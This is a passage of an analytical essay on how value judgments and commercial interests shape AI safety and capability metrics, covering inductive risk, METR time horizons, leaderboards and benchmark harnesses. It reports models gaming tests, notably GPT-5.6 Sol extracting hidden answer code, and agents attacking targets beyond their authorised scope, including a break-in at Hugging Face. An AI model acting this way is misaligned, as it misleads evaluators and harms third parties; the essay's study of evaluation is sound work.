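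In McMullin's terms, these are mostly non-epistemic reasons, because a capability can be dangerous whether or not people have heard of it. They are good reasons for choosing which result to show a legislature, but a developer who used them to choose which risks to measure could miss a serious danger that few people have thought about. The list also doesn't include agreement with other metrics as a separate item, although a rigorous evaluation would presumably need some such agreement.

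### Keeping several metrics

The same practitioner suspects that an evaluation designed to be both insightful and persuasive will be neither, which is a reason to use more than one evaluation. A developer could use expert review to discover failures, an attack success rate to track known failures across versions, and a harm estimate to inform the release decision.

Boyer-Kassem allows a similar arrangement for theories. He thinks a scientist deciding which theory to pursue has to rank them, but a university can teach two rival theories and a funding agency can support both. If the top two theories excel on different criteria, the agency could set aside their majority judgment ranking and treat them as equals.

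A release decision is a yes or a no, so a developer with three metrics needs a rule for combining their results. Requiring a system to pass all three prevents a good score on one from offsetting a bad score on another, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each metric wrongly fails 5% of safe systems, and the errors are independent, this rule wrongly fails 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of safe systems.

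When a panel grades metrics, the order in which it combines the grades can change which metric wins. In an example from Boyer-Kassem, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria, and each theory gets four Goods and five Fairs. One theory wins if the panel combines each scientist's grades first, and the other wins if it combines the grades on each criterion first. He recommends starting with each scientist's grades, because people interpret the criteria differently and this method allows them to. Starting with the criteria gives the panel a collective grade on each one, which it can cite as a reason for its choice. A regulator who has to justify a decision in public may therefore prefer that order, if the panel agrees on definitions of the criteria before grading.

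## How judgments about harm enter a metric

A regulator who has chosen a metric still has to decide what score is good enough. More testing can reduce doubt about whether a system is safe but never remove it, and at some point the regulator has to treat the system as safe or unsafe. How sure the regulator should be depends partly on what would happen if the decision were wrong.

### The argument from inductive risk

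In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner used this point to argue that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength of evidence required should depend on how serious a mistake would be. People want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

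Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and showed that the risk arises long before a scientist announces a conclusion. In one of her cases, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which growths were cancerous, and their disagreement affected how dangerous the pollutant dioxin appeared. Classifying doubtful growths as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while classifying them as harmless raises the chance of missing a real danger. A judge who labels a chatbot's half-compliant answers faces the same choice, and thousands of those labels may go into one attack success rate.

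The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson has applied the argument to machine learning. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* uses her example of a program that distinguishes people from other shapes. A fairly inaccurate program is acceptable if it only switches on office lights, but not if it helps a car avoid collisions.

### When to call a system unsafe

Decision theory turns the argument into a rule. Let *p* be the probability, on all the available evidence, that a system is unsafe. Let *C*₁ be the cost of a false alarm, which means flagging a safe system, and *C*₂ the cost of a missed danger, which means passing an unsafe one. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the system is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. Passing the system has an expected cost of *pC*₂. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

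*pC*₂ > (1 − *p*)*C*₁

*p*(*C*₁ + *C*₂) > *C*₁

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

Suppose a games company worries that its chatbot might swear at customers, and a needless delay would be three times as bad as the swearing. The threshold for delaying release is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Suppose instead that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and missing the danger would be 999 times as bad as a needless delay. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%. If the evidence suggested a 5% probability of a problem in both cases, the company should release the chatbot and hold back the other model.

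Under this rule, a threshold also implies a judgment about harm. Anyone who passes systems once the probability of danger falls below 5% is acting as if a missed danger were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not they have thought about it. When *C*₂ is much larger than *C*₁, the threshold is close to *C*₁/*C*₂. Two people who disagree tenfold about how bad a disaster would be will therefore set thresholds that differ about tenfold, and more tests of the model will not resolve that disagreement.

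A default assumption can determine which error is more likely, even if no one discusses how harmful each error would be. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes how researchers running clinical trials commonly start from the hypothesis that a new treatment works no better or worse than the existing one, and doctors keep using the existing one unless the trial rejects that hypothesis. When the evidence is weak, the existing treatment therefore stays in use. A developer could use the same statistics to test the hypothesis that a new model is no more dangerous than the last, but if it releases the model unless the test rejects that hypothesis, weak evidence leads to the new model's release.

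### Leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956. On the usual reading, he thought scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities, and the people who act on them can decide for themselves how bad each kind of error would be. A safety tester would then publish *p*, and a hospital and a games company could each apply its own threshold. One report could serve readers with very different needs without imposing the tester's view of harm on any of them. But Jeffrey himself was more cautious. As Sterkenburg notes, he wrote that we "seem to have been driven to" this view if accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's business, and that it would face "great difficulties".

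Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and could be wrong about that too. His argument is not entirely convincing, because people can report how confident they are without accepting a further claim about their confidence. But a practical version of the objection is harder to avoid. To get from transcripts to a figure of 5%, a tester has to choose the prompts, the judge and the statistical model, and decide how to handle odd cases. Nobody can attach a probability to every alternative at each step, so testers have to make some choices outright, and the harm that could follow from a wrong choice is a reason to choose one option over another.

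Manski recommends reporting a range when the data and credible assumptions do not support a single figure. Suppose they show only that *p* is between 2% and 20%. A reader whose threshold is 1% should flag the system and one whose threshold is 75% should pass it, so neither needs a more exact figure. A reader whose threshold is 10% needs some further principle. A common one is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the better option would have. Under this principle, the reader should flag the system because the midpoint of the range, 11%, is above the threshold. A bolder or more cautious reader could reasonably use a different principle.

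### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI capability, the 50% time horizon. A system's horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long an agent can keep running. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person ten hours in minutes. To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model a large set of software tasks and fits a curve that relates its success to the logarithm of the human time.

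The horizon measures capability, but METR also uses it to judge danger. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it called the model a low-risk, incremental improvement and reported a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Someone who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm should check whether the model would still be low-risk at 350 minutes.

The choice of 50% matters a great deal. Suppose, as a simplification, that the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. The longest task that a model completes at a success rate *s* is then

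50% horizon × (1 − *s*) / *s*

If a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 2.8 hours, a 99% horizon of about seven minutes, and a 10% horizon of about 102 hours. Changing the success rate can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A follows this pattern and has a 50% horizon of ten hours, while model B has a 50% horizon of six hours and its odds of success fall to a quarter whenever the length doubles. Model A ranks higher at 50%, but model B ranks higher at 80%, with a horizon of three hours to model A's 2.5.

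Reporting the 50% horizon makes statistical sense because a modest number of tasks is enough to estimate it, while a 99% horizon would need a very large number, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. This reason is epistemic, but the right horizon for a decision depends on how much harm a failure or a success would do. A company that lets an agent run its payroll unattended needs something close to the 99% horizon. A bank worried about an agent that can attempt a break-in 20 times without detection should look at the 10% horizon.

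Other corrections to the metric have nothing to do with harm. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. If the analysis is sound, people should accept this correction whatever their views about the dangers of AI.

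### 11 hours or 270 hours

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

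| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would give Sol a horizon of nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

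If we want to know how long a task Sol can complete honestly, the cheating attempts are a kind of missing data, because nobody saw what Sol would have done without the shortcut. Counting them all as failures assumes Sol would always have failed, and counting them all as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes task difficulty explains any difference between those runs and the rest. The first and last rows of the table therefore give something like the range that Manski recommends, before allowing for sampling error. Fixing the bugs and rerunning the tasks would narrow that range.

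We might instead want to know what Sol could achieve if nobody enforced the rules. Successful cheating would then sometimes count as success. For example, an agent that breaks into a computer by an unexpected route has still broken in. But finding the answer to a programming exercise doesn't show that an agent could write the program for a customer when there is no answer to find.

Until someone runs the tasks again, the choice of rule also depends on which error would do more harm. If the horizon helps decide whether a model is safe to release, an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake, and METR's standard rule gives the lowest estimate. For someone buying programming help, an overestimate is worse. In a safety test, the standard rule also makes a model appear less capable, and therefore less dangerous, the more it cheats. METR avoided this problem by using other benchmark scores and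 the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models. It reported the cheating separately as an undesirable tendency.

For a metric like this one, the two kinds of question separate fairly well:

| Choice | What evidence can settle | What depends on the cost of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Whether results on them predict results in real work | Which kinds of work would be dangerous in the wrong hands |
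| Success rate | How quickly success falls as tasks get longer | Whether rare successes or rare failures do the damage |
| Cheating | What the model does once the bugs are fixed | Which way to err until then |
| Interval | How wide it is | Which end of it to act on |

### Later results and an estimate near the limit

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

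Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favour tidy tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on actual research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This dispute is about accuracy, and better data could resolve it.

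In another METR study from the same month, the estimate fell almost exactly on a threshold set by Anthropic. The threshold is reached when Anthropic's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer internal monitoring by then. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an estimate of 1.9 times from benchmark scores alone, with a narrower 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which on a simple reading puts AI's contribution slightly below the threshold.

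We cannot tell from these figures whether Anthropic has crossed its line, but suppose the probability that it has is 40%. By the rule above, Anthropic should then act as if it has crossed the line if a missed danger would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm would mean paying for security and monitoring somewhat early, while a missed danger could mean the theft of a very powerful model. The precautions therefore look worthwhile well before the evidence is conclusive.

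The study also shows a weakness in Jeffrey's division of labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can combine METR's estimate with their own view of the harms, but they have to take much of the estimate on trust.

### What counts as harm, and how much

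To apply the threshold rule, a tester must already know which systems are unsafe and what *C*₂ is, and both require a definition of harm. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) recommend choosing a definition of a broad value, such as fairness or safety, by asking what purpose the value serves in the situation. They observe that safety covers many kinds of risk, and that risks to mental health are much harder to quantify than the risk of dying from a particular disease. A tester who leaves out the risks that are hard to quantify in effect counts their harm as zero.

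Several disagreements about harm are easy to miss because they look like details of scoring. If a chatbot repeats bomb-making instructions available in a public library, its answer is harmful by one standard, but by another it is harmful only if it made the attacker more likely to succeed. A rude joke may count as harm, or only as offence. A refusal can also be harmful, for instance when a frightened parent asks what dose of a medicine is poisonous, but an attack success rate does not measure that harm.

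Evidence can still help people choose a definition. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe simulations of bank lending that compared two measures of fairness. Requiring the bank to approve equal shares of applicants from different groups sometimes left the disadvantaged group worse off, because many people received loans they could not repay. Requiring equal false positive rates avoided this disparity. Anyone who cares about fairness because of its effect on people's finances has a reason to prefer the second measure, although the simulations cannot establish that finances are what matters.

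Severity scales raise a similar problem. As the review of 210 benchmarks found, few of them distinguish levels of severity, and fewer still justify the levels. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two models cause these harms per million conversations:

| Model | Minor harms | Severe harms | Total if a severe harm counts as 5 minor ones | Total if it counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 1,050 | 2,000 |
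| B | 500 | 40 | 700 | 4,500 |

Model B is safer on the first scale and model A on the second. The order changes when one severe harm counts as much as about 17 minor ones. Better testing would improve the counts, but it would not establish how many insults are as bad as one serious injury, or whether it makes sense to add them up at all. A tester who numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5 and takes an average has still chosen relative weights, which very few people would defend for insults and mass poisonings.

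### Whether evidence could ever be enough

So far, judgments about harm have mattered because the evidence is incomplete or because someone has to act. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that epistemic criteria such as Kuhn's can never be enough to choose between hypotheses. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, bases this claim on the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem is, roughly, that no method of learning from data does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

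Suppose two methods fit every test result for a model so far, but disagree about three untested prompts. One predicts safe behaviour on all three, and the other predicts unsafe behaviour on all three. The model could show any of eight patterns of behaviour on these prompts, from safe on all three to unsafe on all three. Across the eight patterns, each method makes 24 predictions and gets 12 right. If the patterns are equally likely, past accuracy gives no reason to trust one method more than the other.

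Dotan concludes that accuracy alone cannot favour one theory over others. Simplicity and the other traditional criteria don't help much, in her view, because any purely epistemic case for them would have to rest on accuracy. She thinks non-epistemic values are the natural way to settle the choice. If she is right, even a scientist with unlimited time and no practical decision to make would need more than accuracy to favour one theory.

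The weak point is the assumption that every pattern is equally likely. It implies that a model's behaviour on a thousand prompts carries no information about its behaviour on the next one, as if each response depended on the toss of a fair coin. That is a substantive assumption, though it may sound like the absence of one. Sterkenburg calls it question-begging. Nobody who tests AI systems believes it, because if they did, they would have no reason to run a test.

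Giving equal weight to every possibility also leads to contradictions. In a well-known example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is one half. But the area of a face can be anything up to 4 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the chance is a quarter, and if all volumes are equally likely, it is an eighth. Similarly, if "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely labels, the chance of a safe response is one half, but it drops to a third if someone divides "unsafe" into "offensive" and "dangerous". Choosing one description would avoid the contradiction, but that choice is an assumption about the problem, and Dotan's argument is supposed to work without any.

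Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, also deny that the theorem makes all hypotheses equally accurate on average. They add a positive argument based on Robot Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results, apparently using only epistemic values. This example is less persuasive than their criticism of Dotan, because engineers had to give the robot some standard for when a result is good enough. If its conclusions were about poisons, the harm an error could cause would be a reason to make that standard stricter.

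Sterkenburg accepts a more modest lesson from the theorem, which is that every learning method relies on assumptions. This follows from weaker versions of the theorem, which do not treat all possibilities as equally likely but still show that any method will fail in some circumstances. But the assumptions can come from knowledge of the subject. The designers of an early program for reading handwritten digits knew enough about images to assume that a shape detector useful in one part of an image would be useful in others. Similarly, a safety tester might assume that a model that refuses a request will usually refuse a reworded version, and can check whether it does.

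Johnson's case for the stronger claim does not depend on the theorem. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), she draws on Longino to argue that there is no firm boundary between epistemic and other values. First, social values can affect the justification for choosing a criterion. If accepted theories ignore women, preferring theories that are consistent with them helps keep women invisible, even though consistency sounds purely epistemic. Second, social values can affect what a criterion means in practice. Researchers testing a sleeping drug treated the male body as standard, which was simple but relied on a social assumption. They did not allow for differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women ended up taking doses that were too high.

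This is a fair warning for safety testing. A benchmark with only English prompts is also simple, but whoever chose English decided whose safety the score describes. The argument doesn't show, however, that accuracy is just another social value. The sleeping drug trials gave wrong predictions about women, and anyone could criticise that as an epistemic fault. Sterkenburg adds that the general principles of learning from data come largely from theoretical work on rationality and accuracy, and that engineers can appeal to those reasons in any social setting. He agrees with Johnson that non-epistemic judgments are inevitable in practice, because designers also have to consider matters such as computing costs. He therefore prefers to say that designers rely on both kinds of reason. That seems right for safety metrics too, because if every reason were equally political, nobody could object that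 a metric is inaccurate without taking a side.

### Limits on the influence of values

Douglas distinguishes two roles for values, which offers a way to tell when judgments about harm are legitimate and when they go too far. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice. This is acceptable when researchers decide what to study or rule out an experiment as unethical, but not when they decide what the evidence shows. In an indirect role, a value only helps determine how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong.

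A tester who counts Sol's cheating as failure because the lower figure would allow a release is giving a value a direct role, which is wishful thinking. Values play an indirect role when a tester reports the higher figure as an upper limit because underestimating a dangerous model would be worse than overestimating it. This preference for caution should matter less as the evidence improves, and a rerun without the bugs could make it irrelevant. A tester who wants to allow the release would still be influenced by that wish after the rerun, or would avoid the rerun because of it.

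Steel (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk*, defends the distinction between epistemic and other values and uses it to support the argument from inductive risk. He defines epistemic values much as McMullin does, as those that promote the attainment of truths. This gives a principled way to limit other values, by asking whether they get in the way of finding the truth. A strict safety threshold passes this test because it changes what people do with a probability without changing the probability itself. Dropping embarrassing prompts from a benchmark fails the test, even for a good cause, and so does exaggerating a danger to win support for regulation.

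Motives are a poor guide to whether an influence is legitimate. Sterkenburg borrows an example from Ward, in which a politician who owns a nursing home company votes for better healthcare for the elderly to make money. The needs of elderly people might still justify the vote. Similarly, a company may adopt a strict metric because it expects to score well, and the metric may still be a good one. Outsiders can examine the justification for the metric if the company publishes it.

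They can do this most easily if the people responsible settle the judgments about harm before testing starts. A regulator could tell the tester which harms to count, how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and which way to err in doubtful cases. The tester could then work without relying on a personal view of harm, and nobody could adjust the instructions to suit the results. Unexpected problems will still come up, as they did when METR applied its standard rule for cheating to Sol, a model that cheated often. METR then published the estimate under all three rules, so readers were free to disagree with its choice.

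## How commercial interests affect the choice of metrics

Companies that sell AI systems pay for many of the tests of those systems, often run the tests themselves, choose which results to publish, and decide which score would stop a release. They have an interest in the outcome at every step, and they can make their products look better without publishing a false number. For example, a company might report only the test on which its product does well, or run a fair test under the conditions that suit its product best.

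However, a developer can have an interest in a result without biasing it. Every developer wants to look safe, and one whose system really is safe will also publish good scores. To judge particular cases, we need to know when an interest biases the choice of metric and roughly how large the effect tends to be.

### When an interest becomes a bias

The argument from inductive risk makes bias harder to identify. If researchers have to weigh possible errors by their consequences, a company can defend almost any convenient method by saying that it weighs the errors differently. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge 2020) discusses bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics that is toxic because it resembles the hormone oestrogen. Many government-funded studies found that it causes cancer, while industry-funded experiments kept using a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen.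 The manufacturers could reply that the chemical has valuable uses and that they worry more than their critics about a false alarm.

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt offered a way to reject this reply without pretending that science is free of values. In *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009), he argues that research can be defective as a source of knowledge because of someone's preferences about the outcome. On his account, as Ohnesorge reports it, bias occurs when researchers break a standard their community shares, written or unwritten, to make a preferred result more likely. No evidence dictates exactly how a community should balance false alarms against missed dangers, but its members need to settle on some balance to rely on one another's results. Researchers who secretly depart from the shared standard exploit that trust.

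This definition requires evidence of a broken standard and of a purpose, but AI testing has few shared standards to break. As described earlier, researchers haven't agreed on how many attempts to use when measuring an attack success rate, or on how to count a half-compliant answer. A developer can therefore choose the most flattering option without violating any standard, so bias can rarely be proved even though there are many opportunities for it.

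Ohnesorge objects that Wilholt's definition of bias doesn't cover flawed standards. If a whole industry adopts a lenient method, a company that follows it breaks no convention and so doesn't count as biased under Wilholt's definition. Ohnesorge calls this structural industry bias. He proposes treating every convention as provisional and continuing to check it against evidence. For safety metrics, it makes sense to ask both whether a company broke a shared standard to get the result it wanted and whether the standard itself is sound.

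### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medical researchers have measured the effects of sponsorship more thoroughly than researchers in most other fields, because clinical trial reports usually state who funded the trial. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

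Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The evidence on harmful side effects was too weak to show a difference.

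The reviewers also found that the company-funded studies scored no worse on the standard checklist of methods. They did better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or researchers who received which treatment. The usual checks therefore did not reveal the cause of the difference. One possible cause is the choice of comparison, since a new drug looks better against a placebo than against the best existing treatment. Some of the difference may also arise without bias, because companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs that already look promising.

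A more recent study of highly cited trials, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The first rate is only about 1.15 times the second, but the study reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes the difference sound much larger.

Judging by these figures, a sponsor's influence tends to shift results moderately and leaves no obvious fault in any single study. The effect could be larger in AI, because a developer can test its own product many times before outsiders see it.

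### Which metrics get funded

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a capability metric consisting of very difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write. The problems were new and unpublished so that no model could have been trained on them. According to Fortune (2025), existing models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2% of them, and OpenAI's o3 then solved just over 25% in a demonstration.

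OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but this became public only on the day it announced o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch holds back. A contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that contributors had not been told about the funding. An Epoch director apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch accepted it should have been more open.

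The secrecy broke the widely shared standard that researchers disclose who funds them. But nobody has shown that it raised o3's score, and OpenAI denied using the problems to develop the model, so the case shows only an opportunity for bias. Epoch can use the 50 questions it holds back to check whether a model was trained on the other 250, because such a model should do noticeably worse on the unseen 50. With so few questions, though, the check isn't very sensitive. If a model scored about 25%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two sets, so only a larger gap would be good evidence of a problem.

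Funding can also influence a field without any secrecy. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) examines the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. Deep learning needs a great deal of data and computing power, and rival methods worked better with less. Its success in a 2012 image-recognition contest drew researchers to it and encouraged them to judge all methods in conditions where data and computing power were plentiful. Those conditions favored deep learning and the companies that could afford them.

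Safety metrics could develop in a similar way if companies pay for tests of the failures they know how to fix and nobody pays for tests of other failures. Even if each benchmark were accurate and each funder honest, the benchmarks together could make AI systems look safer than they are. This would not be bias under Wilholt's definition, but it could be under Ohnesorge's broader notion.

### Which results get reported

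Desai's team checked 11 recent commercial model releases for the benchmarks in their study. At least eight reported a version of MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Three reported accuracy on BBQ, the bias benchmark described earlier, and for two of them (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) it was the only bias benchmark. Desai and colleagues conclude that this leaves a significant gap in how companies evaluate their models.

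Developers benefit from reporting accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, because the score tends to rise as their models improve at reasoning. But BBQ is also well known and simple to score automatically, and reusing it makes releases easier to compare. If a company ran other bias tests and left out the bad results, that would be much stronger evidence of commercial influence than the choice of a popular benchmark, but nobody has shown that this happened.

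There is better evidence of selection on Chatbot Arena, the LMArena leaderboard based on users' votes between anonymous answers, which is closer to a capability metric than a safety metric. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings, from which anyone can calculate one model's chance of beating another:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish the score of only one. In the run-up to Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they say so in the paper.

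How much Meta could have gained is disputed. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, each received 3,000 votes, and every contest was an even match. The share of votes a version won would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about six rating points. The best of 27 such scores is on average two standard deviations too high, so luck would add about 13 points to the top score.

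In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates a similar gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues get much larger gains from a simulation, although they give 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects, rightly it seems, that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose themselves.

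Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Given the published margins of error, identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so a gap this large is unsurprising, but it shows that luck can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

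LMArena argues that the gap, if real, does no harm, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also says that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, that LMArena's testing policy has been public since March 2024, and that votes cast after a model's release soon remove the effect of luck. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. LMArena's first replies disappointed Simon Willison, who writes about AI on his blog, because they did not address the unpublished scores. The public could have used those scores to judge how reliably each company builds good models.

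This case comes closer than any other in this section to bias in Wilholt's sense, because a scientist who ran an experiment 27 times and published only the best result would break a basic standard, even if the host allowed it. But Meta's versions were not all repetitions of one experiment, and the leaderboard's rules allowed the practice. The evidence supports the claim that selection can inflate a published score, probably by a modest amount, but doesn't show that Meta intended to mislead anyone.

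### How the test is set up

The capability metric ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system works out the rules of unfamiliar games. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the nonprofit behind the test published results under two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the games.

| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
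| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | About $19,000 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | Not given |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The choice of set-up affected the score far more than the amount of reasoning did.

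OpenAI announced the 99.9% score and said that Astra had reached the limit of the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this score with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got using the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that same harness, 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's.

OpenAI had argued for a different set-up before it had public Astra results to defend. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) appeared five weeks before Astra's release and made the case using GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument has some merit, because customers can use the same features and a test that leaves them out may underestimate the performance customers will get. Sol would presumably also have scored well above 7.8% with the Provider Adapter, which makes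 the popular comparison even less fair to Sol.

The choice of harness was disclosed, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that results come from one of two set-ups, so the testing itself shows no bias. But OpenAI's emphasis on the higher figure shows the influence of a commercial interest, and readers who saw only that figure could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Commercial interests can also favour a low score when people use a capability metric to judge danger. A company will choose a set-up that brings out everything its model can do when it wants to impress customers, but may be tempted to use a weaker one when it wants to reassure a regulator about hacking. The higher score is usually more relevant to a safety decision, since a determined attacker will also look for the best set-up. A regulator could therefore require companies to test dangerous capabilities with set-ups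 at least as good as those they use in advertising.

### Who does the scoring

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own research and development its AI model, Claude, "leads". The index measures capability, but it also matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research leaves people less time to notice problems. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

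A model that rates work by a closely related model might give it too much credit. But the index counts any work that the raters wrongly credit to Claude, and it was under 1% in February. The raters were therefore wrongly crediting Claude with at most about 1% of the work that people led. If that error rate stayed the same, almost all of the rise to 26% is real. The rate might have changed, however, if Anthropic switched to a newer rating model or if Claude began to write more of the records that the raters read. People could check this by rating a random sample from each month without seeing the model's ratings.

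It is also unclear whether Anthropic would want the index to err high or low, since a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators. This is another case where commercial interests had an opportunity to distort a rating, but there is no evidence that they did.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes a safety metric that the company built and scored itself. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI created an evaluation of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0%. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. If Astra had them, the two figures are not comparable.

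An outside test ranked the models in the opposite order. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute turned off OpenAI's cyberattack filters and gave both models tasks in a simulated environment. A pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

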